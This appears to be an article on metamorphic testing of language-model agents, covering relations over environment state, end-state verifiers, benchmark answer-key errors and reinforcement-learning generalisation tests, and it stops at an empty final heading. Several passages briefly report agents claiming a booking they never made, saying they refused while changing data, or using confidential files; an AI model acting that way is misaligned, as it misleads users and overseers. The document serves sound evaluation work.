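# Metamorphic relations over environment state for testing language-model agents

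## Metamorphic testing and the parts of an agent task

Metamorphic testing is a way to check software without knowing the correct output in advance. The tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks that the two outputs are related as expected. The rule linking the two runs is called a metamorphic relation. Software engineers have used the method since 1998 on compilers, databases and search engines, and they now apply it to language-model agents, which pursue a task by calling tools or operating an interface over several steps.

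An agent's input includes both the request it receives and the environment state, which is everything the agent's actions can read or change, including files, database records, interface elements, settings and the clock. A metamorphic relation over environment state specifies how the correct outcome must change, if at all, when a tester alters that state, for instance by renaming a file, reordering a menu or marking a bill as paid.

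### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a short list is in alphabetical order. The oracle problem arises when the right result is hard to determine, as with the output of a large numerical simulation or the exact machine code a compiler should produce. A person then has to inspect the results by hand, or the test cannot happen.

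The standard illustration of metamorphic testing uses the sine function. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, ask whether −0.5365 is a correct value for sin(12). Most people don't know, but they may remember from school that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. The tester can therefore run the program on 12 and on π − 12 (about −8.858) and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester doesn't need to know the true value of sin(12) to find it. The original input is the source test case and the altered one is the follow-up test case.

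If a program violates a metamorphic relation, it is faulty, but a program that satisfies the relation may be faulty too. For example, a program that returned zero for every input would satisfy the sine relation. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, describe metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the function under test. In the vocabulary of Barr and colleagues, a relation gives a partial oracle.

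Metamorphic testing goes back to a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*, by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). They thought it wasteful that testers study the test cases that reveal errors but discard the ones that pass, and proposed using the passing ones to build new test cases. Segura and colleagues point out that checks based on mathematical identities already existed. Chen's contribution was to generalise from identities to relations of any type, including inequalities. For example, a search engine should return at least as many results for one keyword as for that keyword plus another.

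The examples in the 1998 report include binary search, shortest paths and systems of linear equations, but not sine. Linear equations are the most useful example here. Swapping two equations in a system leaves the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients swaps the corresponding entries in the solution. Chen and colleagues gave a faulty solver that finds the right answer, (0, 0, 1/3), to a system of three equations, and substituting that answer back into the equations confirms it. When the second and third equations are swapped, the same solver reports that no solution exists. The program chose its pivot, the coefficient it divides by, incorrectly, and the original order of the equations had hidden the fault.

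One relation can be used in any number of tests, which explains much of the method's appeal in industry. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users. Language models were an obvious next target because their answers are open-ended and take a lot of work to grade. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Chen, covers 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, 70 of which test the models or systems built on them.

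### Instruction, initial state, tools, verifier

For an agent, the text of the final reply is a poor thing to compare. An agent can report that it has booked a flight when it has booked nothing. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, a benchmark of agents that handle calendars, travel, customer support and online orders, therefore judges the state the agent leaves behind, and defines a task by four parts that serve well in general:

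- an instruction in ordinary language;
- an initial state of the environment;
- a set of tools, which reach the model through a tool schema (their names, descriptions and argument structure);
- a verifier, a program that looks at the initial state and the final state and decides whether the agent did the task correctly.

The final state is the environment state when the agent stops. The harness is the software between the model and the environment that shows the model its observations, offers it the tools and executes its calls. In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob, with one flight at 500 and another at 300. The verifier checks that the booking on the cheaper flight has Bob's name and the status "confirmed", but does not check how many searches the agent ran.

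Even a task with a verifier has an oracle problem as soon as anything in the environment changes. The flight verifier stores the answer for one particular table of prices, and swapping the fares makes that answer wrong. Deployed agents usually have no verifier at all.

### A relation as a pair of maps

Write a task as T = (d, s₀, U, v), for instruction, initial state, tools and verifier, and let C(T) be the set of final states that count as correct, that is, every state s for which v(s₀, s) = 1. A metamorphic relation then consists of two maps. The map g turns the task into a changed task. The map h turns final states of the original task into final states of the changed one. The relation holds when

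C(g(T)) = h(C(T)).

Applying h to each correct final state of the original task gives exactly the set of correct final states of the changed task. In Chen's equations, g would swap two columns and h would exchange two entries in the solution.

Earlier definitions for agents cover parts of this. Gupta pairs a change to the instruction with an expected relation between final states, usually the identity, and does not change the environment. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) also changes the problem statement, using seven changes that preserve its meaning and one control that alters it. *MetaSpace* (2026) transforms an embodied agent's input, such as what it sees, and applies a true-or-false test to the pair of outputs. If g can act on any part of the task, including the stored records, one definition covers all three.

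The definition doesn't mention an agent, so whether C(g(T)) equals h(C(T)) depends only on the two tasks. Testers have to establish that the equality holds before running any model, because a mistake here will later look like a failure of the agent. *EnvOS* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that operate computer applications, has a similar requirement called intervention validity, meaning that the environment must undergo the intended change, at the intended point, "without unintended side effects".

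### The Northwind invoice

Suppose an agent works in a company's accounting system and receives the instruction "pay the most recent unpaid Northwind invoice". The system holds two invoices from the supplier Northwind, both unpaid: INV-17, dated 1 March 2026, for €1,250.40, and INV-09, dated 3 February 2026, for €980.00. Each has a PDF in a shared folder, and a list page shows the newest invoice first. The agent can search, open records and make payments. The verifier accepts a final state that contains one new payment of €1,250.40 against INV-17 and no other change to the accounts.

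Six changes to the environment give six relations:

| Change made by g | Correct payment | What h does to a correct final state | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the PDF of INV-17 from "northwind-march" to "scan-0417" | INV-17, €1,250.40 | Gives the file its new name | Invariance |
| Reorder the list so that the smallest amount comes first | INV-17, €1,250.40 | Keeps the new order | Invariance |
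| Move every date, and the clock, 28 days later | INV-17, €1,250.40 | Moves every date 28 days later, the payment date included | Invariance |
| Add an unpaid invoice for €310.00 from another supplier | INV-17, €1,250.40 | Adds that invoice, still unpaid | Invariance |
| Disable the "Pay" button on the invoice page, so that payments go only through a separate payments screen | INV-17, €1,250.40 | Keeps the button disabled | Path-changing |
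| Mark INV-17 as paid | INV-09, €980.00 | Replaces the agent's payment of INV-17 with a payment of INV-09, and shows INV-17 as paid beforehand | Output-changing |

Under an invariance relation, the correct outcome stays the same apart from a known relabelling or shift. The map h is rarely strictly the identity, since the final state must still contain the renamed file or the extra invoice. But h only repeats the edit that g made, and the agent has to bring about the same changes as before.

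A path-changing relation keeps the goal but blocks the usual way of reaching it. It can't be distinguished from an invariance relation by h alone, because both leave the correct final states undisturbed. They differ in whether the actions of a successful source run still work when replayed in the changed environment, after translating any names, positions and dates that g altered. If g reorders the list, the translated actions still work, because the agent can click the second row instead of the first. If g disables the button, no translation works, and the agent has to find the payments screen.

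An output-changing relation changes the correct final state in a predictable way. For example, if somebody has already marked INV-17 as paid, an agent that replays the old steps would pay Northwind €1,250.40 twice in an accounting system that doesn't block duplicate payments.

The same sort of edit can produce different kinds of relation, depending on the whole task. The extra invoice is a distractor, meaning material with no bearing on the correct outcome, because it comes from another supplier. If the tester had instead added an unpaid Northwind invoice dated 5 March, that would be the invoice to pay. Renaming the PDF is harmless only if g also updates the link from the accounting record to the file. If the agent could find invoices only by searching file names, removing "northwind" from the name would make the usual search fail, and the relation would be path-changing. Segura and colleagues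 allow for this in ordinary software by attaching preconditions that limit which source cases a relation applies to.

The test in the last row of the table detects a fault that the original task misses. An agent that always pays the latest Northwind invoice, without checking whether it has already been paid, passes the original task but fails once INV-17 is marked as paid. An agent that pays the largest unpaid invoice passes both tests, because INV-17 is both larger and later than INV-09, and after the change only INV-09 is unpaid. Swapping the two invoices' dates would detect this second fault.

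Two recent systems apply output-changing changes differently. *EnvLunch* (2026), a method for training agents on databases, deletes rows and rescales numeric columns to make several altered copies that the agent never sees. It then executes the agent's submitted sequence of actions on those copies, without running the agent again, to check that the sequence carries out the same computation as the original when the data differ. *EnvOS* changes the environment during the run, after the agent has read the old value, such as by moving a clinic session to another location or changing an insurer's policy limit. This tests whether the agent checks the value again before it acts. All six changes in the table are made before the run begins, so they leave the agent with no outdated information to rely on.

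### Comparing two runs, or carrying the verifier over

A relation can do two quite different jobs, and results mean different things depending on which job it did.

When nobody knows the correct answer, the tester compares the final states of two runs. The agent does the original task (the source run) and the changed task (the follow-up run). The tester then applies h to the source run's final state and checks whether the result matches the follow-up run's final state. If the agent pays INV-17 with the list in one order and INV-09 with the list in the other, at least one run went wrong, though the comparison does not show which. If it pays INV-09 both times, the relation holds and the error goes unnoticed. The sine test works the same way and can miss errors for the same reason. The comparison also requires that only one final state is correct, or that the tester can recognise several as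 equivalent.

When the original task already has a verifier, the tester can carry it over to the changed task. If h is reversible, the new verifier undoes h on the follow-up run's final state and hands the result to the old verifier:

v′(s₀′, s′) = v(s₀, h⁻¹(s′)).

For the shifted dates, the tester moves every date in the final state back by 28 days and runs the original check. Where h has no convenient inverse, the tester applies h to the stored correct state and uses the result, one payment of €980.00 against INV-09, as the new expected answer. Either way, each run gets its own verdict, and an agent that pays INV-09 under both list orders now fails twice. Both methods require someone to have already written a sound verifier, and any error in h carries over into the verdicts.

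Gupta's benchmark carries the verifier over in the easy case, where h is the identity and one verifier can judge every rewording of an instruction. Its formal condition requires only that the verifier return the same verdict for both runs, so two failures would satisfy it. The reported figures, however, are success rates, which count those runs as failures. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate fell from 96.88 percent on the original instructions to 88.12 percent on instructions with paraphrases, irrelevant additions and mid-task corrections. Because those changes were to the wording of the task, the results are little evidence of how the same model would handle a reordered list.

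### Random agents and repeated runs

A sine routine always returns the same value for 12, but a language-model agent may pay the right invoice in one run and the wrong one in another, even from an identical starting state. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens this to flaky tests, which pass in one run and fail in the next with no changes in between. Setting the model to always choose its most probable word does not fully remove this variation because, as Zheng and colleagues note, differences in hardware and implementation can still alter the output.

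Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. On five travel-booking tasks with no artificial faults in the tools, the simpler of two agent designs had a pass@1 (the average share of single attempts that succeed) of 87.5 percent. Both of two attempts succeeded in 75 percent of cases. The sample was small, but the gap is what one would expect of an agent that is usually right.

To test an agent with a relation between two tasks, the tester has to state the relation as a claim about success rates. Let p(T) be the probability that a run on task T ends in a correct final state. For an invariance relation, the claim is that p(g(T)) = p(T). If an agent pays INV-17 in 18 of 20 runs with the list in its original order and in 11 of 20 with the order changed, the tester has some evidence against that claim. A single pair of runs would be almost no evidence, because two runs of the same task can differ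 by chance.

Software testers faced this problem long before language models. Barr and colleagues observe that relations requiring equal outputs are usually insufficient for programs whose output varies from run to run. Segura and colleagues credit Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer with one solution, statistical metamorphic testing, which runs the source and follow-up cases many times and applies a hypothesis test to the two sets of outputs. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing agents, combining metamorphic relations with statistical baselines. Its result for a test can be "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail.

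For the other kinds of relation, the tester cannot reasonably require equal success rates. Finding the payments screen takes more steps than pressing a button, so a drop from p(T) to p(g(T)) may reflect a harder task, a weakness in the agent, or both. The tester can still require the agent to succeed at some acceptable rate.

Testing each relation takes many runs, so it matters which relations testers choose. For conventional software, Segura and colleagues found fairly consistently across several studies that relations expose more faults when the follow-up execution differs as much as possible from the source execution. Whether this holds for agents is part of a wider disagreement, with three main views. One is that equivalent presentations of a task should not affect an agent's success, so a loss of success under an invariance relation is itself a defect. Another is that tests should change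 what the agent must do, because an agent that repeats a familiar routine can pass any number of harmless variations. The third is that harmless changes rarely break strong agents, so tests built on them will mostly find no faults.

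## Deciding which final states count as correct

Under any of these views, the tester has to decide when two runs have ended in the same result. Two runs of the Northwind task will rarely leave identical databases, even if the agent pays the right invoice both times, because the payment gets a new row number and timestamp on each run. The tester needs a rule that treats those two databases as the same but distinguishes them from the database left by an agent that pays the invoice twice in one run.

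### Replies, tool calls and end states

Some benchmarks compare an agent's list of tool calls with a stored one, but many different lists can lead to the same result. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent may complete a task with different tools, with the same tools in another order, or by trial and error. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) adds that a matching list doesn't guarantee that the intended change took place.

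Many benchmarks therefore grade the end state. The best-known is τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which the agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop and has to follow a written company policy. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a τ-bench run must end in a state equivalent to the target state produced by executing a reference sequence of tool calls. Any other sequence that reaches the target is equally acceptable.

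This also defines equivalent tool calls. If a(s) is the state that a sequence of calls a produces from state s, then two sequences a and b are equivalent for a task when a(s₀) and b(s₀) count as the same final state. Calls that only read data are then equivalent to no call, and calls that write to separate records can usually be swapped. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a τ-bench customer who wants to cancel one order and change an item in another, where either may come first. But an agent that has to set a customer's address to New York and later restore the Colorado one can't swap those two calls.

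Cuadron and colleagues also compared the number of writes and reads in each run with the numbers in a reference run. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write was associated with an 87 percent drop in the odds of success. For reads, the drop was 4 percent and not statistically significant. This difference is partly built into the benchmark, because τ-bench grades the database and a read can't change it. Even so, runs with quite different numbers of reads succeeded about equally often, and comparing call sequences would have penalised those differences for no reason.

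### Goal fields, ignored fields and protected fields

To define a class of equivalent final states, the tester sorts every field in the environment into three groups. Goal fields are the ones the instruction is about, and they must take the required values. Ignored fields may take any value. All other fields are protected and must keep their initial values.

Let π(s) be the state s with its ignored fields removed. Two final states are equivalent, written s ~ s′, if π(s) = π(s′). The set of correct final states C(T) is one equivalence class, or the union of several if the task has more than one acceptable outcome.

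For the Northwind task, the goal fields are the new payment's invoice, amount and date, and the status of INV-17, which the system sets to "paid". The ignored fields are the payment's row number, its time of day and the access log. INV-09, the supplier's bank details and the PDFs are protected.

If a test forbids every change it doesn't explicitly allow, the tester doesn't have to foresee every kind of damage. Pysklo and colleagues call this rule a closed-world invariant and enforce it in their benchmark of 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. An agent passes a task only if every change between the first and last snapshots either matches a stated assertion or touches only a listed ignored field, such as "updated_at".

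The verifier can't always simply ignore row numbers, because they often link records. If the agent creates a payment and attaches a receipt, the receipt may hold the payment's row number, and the verifier has to replace both numbers with the same neutral label. Ignoring a field also prevents any relation that affects it from exposing errors in that field. For example, if the verifier ignores payment dates, moving the clock 28 days later can't expose an agent that puts the wrong date on a payment.

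Incidental differences appear even when the actions are identical. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs by GPT-4o on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. In four cases the printed output and the verdict matched the record but the database did not. The differences included randomly generated password reset codes, whose exact values don't matter. A verifier that required identical databases would have treated these four faithful replays as different outcomes. The matching verdicts are only modest reassurance, though, because all 71 original runs had failed.

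### A duplicate payment and a renamed record

Suppose the tester has stored one correct final database for the Northwind task, in which the payment is timestamped 10:02. The table compares three possible checks.

| What the run leaves behind | Identical to the stored database? | Does a payment of €1,250.40 against INV-17 exist? | In the correct class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of €1,250.40 against INV-17, at 10:07 | No | Yes | Yes |
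| Two payments of €1,250.40 against INV-17 | No | Yes | No |
| One payment of €1,250.40 against INV-17, and new bank details for Northwind | No | Yes | No |
| One payment of €980.00 against INV-09 | No | No | No |
| After the tester renames INV-17 to INV-83: one payment of €1,250.40 against INV-83 | No | No | Yes, after mapping back |

The verifier can easily miss the duplicate payment, because the two payment records are identical once it drops row numbers and times. A program that stores them as a set will merge them into one and pass the run. To catch the duplicate, the verifier has to compare multisets, which keep count of copies. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that compares the lasting changes an agent makes with those the application approved. The paper also explains that such duplicates arise when a payment service accepts a request,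 its response gets lost, and the workflow tries again.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish net changes from individual writes. If the accounting system erases cancelled payments, an agent that pays INV-09, cancels that payment and then pays INV-17 leaves the same net state as one that pays only INV-17. The tester has to choose in advance whether to compare net changes or individual writes, and individual writes are the safer choice where money moves.

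In the last row of the table, the tester has renamed INV-17 to INV-83 everywhere before the run. The verifier must undo the renaming throughout the final state, including in the payment and the link to the PDF, before it drops the ignored fields and compares. Otherwise it finds INV-17 missing and an unknown invoice paid, and it fails a correct run. The renaming is reversible only if no other record was already named INV-83. If the agent has typed "Payment for INV-83" into a memo line, the verifier must undo the renaming there too, or the memo must be an ignored field.

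More generally, the map h from the definition of a metamorphic relation must send equivalent states to equivalent states, so that if s ~ s′, then h(s) ~ h(s′). Otherwise, two runs that count as the same in the original task could get different verdicts in the changed one.

### Checks in current use

**Matching a target state.** τ-bench compares the final database with a target and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text. The target comes from executing reference calls in the same environment, so it includes anything the system does by itself, such as adding a notification when someone pays an invoice. The comparison also exposes unrelated changes to the database, contrary to what Pysklo and colleagues write about τ-bench, and does not require a single sequence of actions, contrary to what Lu and colleagues write. Its main weakness is that a single target allows only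 one outcome. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) still uses this method, requiring an exact match of the final database on 1,000 tasks.

**Predicates on selected fields.** A predicate checks a few fields and ignores the rest. The flight verifier in Gupta's benchmark checks only the booking on the cheapest flight, so an agent that also booked Bob on the expensive flight would pass. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports the same gap in its own validators, which pass a run even if the agent has created a second record.

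A predicate can also compare the wrong values. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work across several applications, 76 of 135 verifiers initially referred only to values computed during the run. On the Northwind task, such a verifier might check that the payment equals the amount due on whichever invoice the agent picked, and would then accept €980.00 for INV-09. The fix was to replace those values with known correct ones. The benchmark then uses a mutation test to measure how well the verifiers detect incorrect behaviour. A tester could similarly run the Northwind verifier on each final state in the table above.

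**State differences.** The verifier takes snapshots before and after the run and accounts for every change. In Pysklo and colleagues' benchmark, an assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields and an expected count. An expected count of one is enough to catch the duplicate payment. AppWorld, which has 750 tasks, checks the final database against several handwritten assertions, according to *ProST* (2025). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which grades 507 business tasks in a similar way, says that these tests accept alternative solutions and detect collateral changes.

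The snapshots themselves can be incomplete. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a harness that deleted the database after each run and returned only 100 rows for any query without an explicit limit, so it would have missed a faulty payment in row 101. The paper also separates harmless failures from damage, with a separate label for an agent that says it refused but changed the data anyway. On the Northwind task, paying nothing and paying twice are both failures, but only paying twice costs the company money.

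Some requirements concern what the agent tells the user, which no database field records. For 30 of their tasks, Li and colleagues add a rubric of yes-or-no questions about the final reply, such as whether it contains a required disclosure or matches what the agent did. A run must pass both the rubric and the state checks.

Rubrics are a poor substitute for state checks. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with a programmatic check on 99 transcripts from the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The two agreed on 74 percent of the transcripts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, implying that chance alone would have produced about 71 percent agreement. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the two graders were checking different things.

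### Answer keys that are too narrow, too wide or wrong

A class of final states can wrongly exclude valid outcomes or include bad ones. Cuadron and colleagues checked τ-bench's 50 airline tasks against the airline's policy and corrected the reference actions for 24 of them.

Some of the answer keys were too narrow. In one task, the customer wants the second-cheapest flight and two pairs of flights qualify, but the key included only one. In another, a booking could correctly end with either no checked bags or three free ones, but the key accepted only no bags. Among the retail tasks, Cuadron and colleagues found keys that allowed only one cancellation reason when both "ordered by mistake" and "no longer needed" were acceptable. Listing the allowed values is better here than ignoring the field, which would let the agent enter any reason.

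More often the key was wrong. The policy forbids compensation for a delay if the passenger keeps the booking unchanged, but two keys included a certificate, for $150 in one task and $50 in the other. These classes of accepted final states were too narrow, because an agent that obeyed the policy failed, and also too wide, because an agent that issued the certificate could pass.

A few of the 24 corrections probably never affected a verdict. In one, Cuadron and colleagues removed some searches and a calculation from the reference actions, and in another they allowed the same three updates to be made in three different sequences. Neither correction changes the result of comparing final databases, unless the data reflects the sequence of the updates, for instance in a payment history.

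Together, the corrections to the airline tasks raised GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort from 45.3 to 78.9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3 to 72.1, and Qwen3-Thinking-235B's from 49.3 to 58.5. GPT-5 moved from last of the three to first. The wrong keys explain only part of this change, because the revision also clarified vague instructions. Cuadron and colleagues counted 31 of the 50 instructions as lacking detail.

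Others have since acted on these faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public leaderboard, warns of known issues in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The highest accuracy Princeton HAL lists is 58.8 percent on the original tasks and 83.1 percent on a 26-task version without the faulty ones, though the two scores may come from different agents. τ-bench's maintainers issued corrected task sets in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* page.

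In metamorphic testing, a verifier with a wrong answer key can make the benchmark understate how sensitive an agent is to a change in the task. If the tester reuses that verifier for the changed task, a competent agent fails both the source and follow-up runs, so the pair looks stable and adds nothing to the measured difference between source and follow-up results.

Tasks that require no action create the opposite problem. Some τ-bench customers ask for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the initial one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. Requiring the agent to output certain text helps little, since an agent that outputs all the data passes 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks.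 *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged (a separate count from Cuadron and colleagues' 24 faulty tasks). An idle agent satisfies any invariance relation built on such a task, but it fails if the tester makes the ticket refundable.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's ReliabilityBench applies end-state equivalence to changes in the instruction. Its pair of maps, written (φ, ψ), corresponds to g and h in the general definition, with φ acting only on the task description. The benchmark's taxonomy of such changes has four categories:

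- linguistic changes, which replace words with synonyms, paraphrase the request or switch between active and passive voice;
- structural changes, which reorder the constraints or split and merge instructions;
- contextual changes, which add irrelevant information or a correction partway through;
- temporal changes, which use another date format or a relative date such as "tomorrow".

Some of these preserve the correct outcome only under certain conditions. "Tomorrow" can replace 15 January only if the environment's clock shows 14 January, and a correction is harmless only if the corrected request is the same as the original.

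Gupta used 20 tasks, five in each of four domains, with two runs per setting. The tasks were run with two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds reflection on failures. Half the runs included artificial tool faults such as timeouts. The instructions came in three versions: the original; a light rewrite with synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints; and a medium rewrite with added distractors, corrections and paraphrases. Each model had 160 runs per version.

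Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 runs (96.9 percent) with the original instructions and 141 (88.1 percent) with the medium rewrites. GPT-4o fell from 95.0 to 88.75 percent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the simpler design, ReAct, had a slightly smaller drop, from 97.5 to 90.0 percent, than Reflexion, which fell from 96.3 to 86.3 percent.

Two tasks that went wrong after rewriting could have produced all fourteen extra failures, because each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs. The comparison of fault types is even weaker. Gupta ranks rate limits as the most harmful fault because success was 93.75 percent with rate limits alone and 96.25 percent with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs in 80. Both models were also old by late 2026.

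### Right result, unacceptable path

Agents can reach the same final state through very different conduct. An agent might pay INV-17 correctly after looking through confidential payroll files for the amount, or without waiting for a manager's approval. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) studies a similar failure in agents that answer questions from company records. One question is whether Morgan, an employee, could have known by 5 March that a customer might leave. An agent that answers yes because of a report dated 12 March may be right about the customer, but Morgan couldn't have seen that report by then. In one of Flynt's case studies, two language-model judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, while a check of the recorded actions gave it 0 because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

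This is a good reason not to rely on the final state alone, but a tester can add path constraints to the verifier. The verifier then computes v(s₀, s, ρ) instead of v(s₀, s), where ρ is the record of the agent's actions and observations. Li and colleagues define their checks in this general form. If the environment keeps a complete log, the path is already part of the final state, and the tester only has to include the log in the check.

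ToolSandbox, a benchmark of 1,032 scenarios on a simulated phone, has path constraints built in. Lu and colleagues define milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while mobile service is off. The agent has to turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, and only then send the message. The message database must end up with the right phone number and roughly the right text. If the agent triggers a minefield, its score for the whole run is zero. GPT-4 triggered one in a task where no tool gave the current time, by inventing a timestamp and using it in a calculation. Minefields catch only events that someone has thought to list, so they complement a full state difference but can't replace it.

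Path constraints make metamorphic relations harder to write, because h has to translate the path as well as the final state. One of the text-message milestones names the tool "search_contacts", so if the tester renames that tool, every run will miss the milestone unless the tester updates it too. Relations that change the path are harder still. If the tester disables the "Pay" button, a rule that the agent must press it rejects the only remaining route, whereas a rule that no payment may precede approval still works. Flynt's contracts are closer to the second rule, because they specify what the agent must check and which evidence it may not use but leave the sequence of actions open.

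## Variation and symmetry tests in reinforcement learning

Before language models could operate software, researchers trained neural networks to play games and control simulated robots, and they faced many of the same questions about altered environments. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program learns a policy, usually a neural network, that takes in an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and picks an action. The main results here date from 2018 to 2022 and concern small networks, each trained on a single game or control task. The test designs are still more useful than the results, which are weak evidence of how often a current language-model agent fails.

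### Generated levels and the generalisation gap

Reinforcement learning benchmarks commonly trained and tested a policy on the same game levels, so a policy could score highly by memorising a route instead of learning to play. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun to distinguish the two. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind fixed and moving obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

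CoinRun uses procedural generation, in which a program creates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues trained some policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million time steps. They then compared success on the training levels with success on unseen levels, averaging each score over 10,000 attempts. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a simple three-layer network and by a deeper one.

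| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. For the deeper network, this generalisation gap almost closed after training on several thousand levels. The simple network's gap shrank partly through a ten-point drop in its score on the training levels, presumably because it could no longer memorise them all. In a second game, with random mazes, a gap of almost 12 points remained after training on 16,000 levels.

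Comparing success on training levels and unseen levels is looser than a metamorphic relation, because no transformation turns a particular training level into a particular unseen one, and each level needs its own sequence of moves. But the same generator produces both sets of levels, so they are equally hard on average, and a difference in average success has to come from the agent's familiarity with the training levels. The comparison also avoids the oracle problem, because the game records whether the character got the coin.

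Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to 16 games, collectively named Procgen. They recommend training a policy on 500 levels of a game and testing it on the full range. Policies overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. A generator can also produce impossible levels, and failing one would look like a fault in the policy, but Cobbe and colleagues believe over 99 percent of the levels in each game are solvable.

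Cobbe and colleagues also trained policies on a fixed sequence of levels, where a policy had to finish the first level to reach the second. In most games, the policies became competent at the first several levels. Putting the levels in random order then showed that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Irrelevant features of an observation

A new level changes the layout, obstacles and scenery together, so the gap between training and test performance doesn't show what the policy was relying on. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues isolated one cause. They trained policies on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving forward, and used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen,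 which is a good guide to progress if every run through a level goes the same way.

Song and colleagues then trained a policy that could see only the scoreboard and timer, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard and timer with a black rectangle during training, average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the effect was real but modest. The saliency maps had also highlighted clouds and background textures, which the rectangle did not cover.

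They call this observational overfitting, and model it by splitting each observation into two parts:

o = (f(s), n(s, k)).

Here s is the underlying state of the game, f(s) shows it in the same form on every level, and n(s, k) shows it in a form specific to level k. The rules of the game never change, so the best action depends only on s, and a policy that ignores n does equally well on every level.

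Training may not produce that policy. Suppose the policy is linear and n also contains enough information to work out the best action. The policy can take a share α of its decision from f and 1 − α from n. On a single training level, every value of α gives the same actions and reward, so the score can't be used to choose between them. On a new level the encoding in n is different, and only α = 1 still works. Song and colleagues proved that, in a simple one-step version of this problem, ordinary gradient descent starting from random weights cannot remove the dependence on n.

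Changing n but not s gives an invariance relation that holds by construction. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle to six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. It changes the colours of objects, the camera position and the background, but keeps the physics the same. Each change has an adjustable strength from 0 to 1.

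The best policies trained without distractions lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6 or a camera strength of 0.2. Blending less than 10 percent of an unfamiliar video into the background was enough to do the same. Training with distractions helped with backgrounds but hardly at all with colours. Stone and colleagues also combined all three changes at a mild setting, in both training and testing. One learning method's average score fell from 836 on the original tasks to 182, and another's fell from 820 to 317.

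The combined changes lowered scores more than the separate results would suggest. For one method with moving distractions, policies kept 80 percent of their original score under camera changes, 97 percent under colour changes and 87 percent under background changes. If these effects were independent, policies would keep about 68 percent under the combination, but they kept only 42 percent. A tester who tries only one harmless change at a time can therefore miss much of an agent's sensitivity.

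Camera changes also show that an invariance relation is a fair test only if the altered observations still contain the information the task requires. Moving the camera doesn't affect which action is best, but it can hide what the policy needs to see. Stone and colleagues measured the extreme case by pointing the camera backwards. At their medium setting with moving distractions, the methods they tested barely outperformed this blind baseline.

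### Mirrored states and MDP homomorphisms

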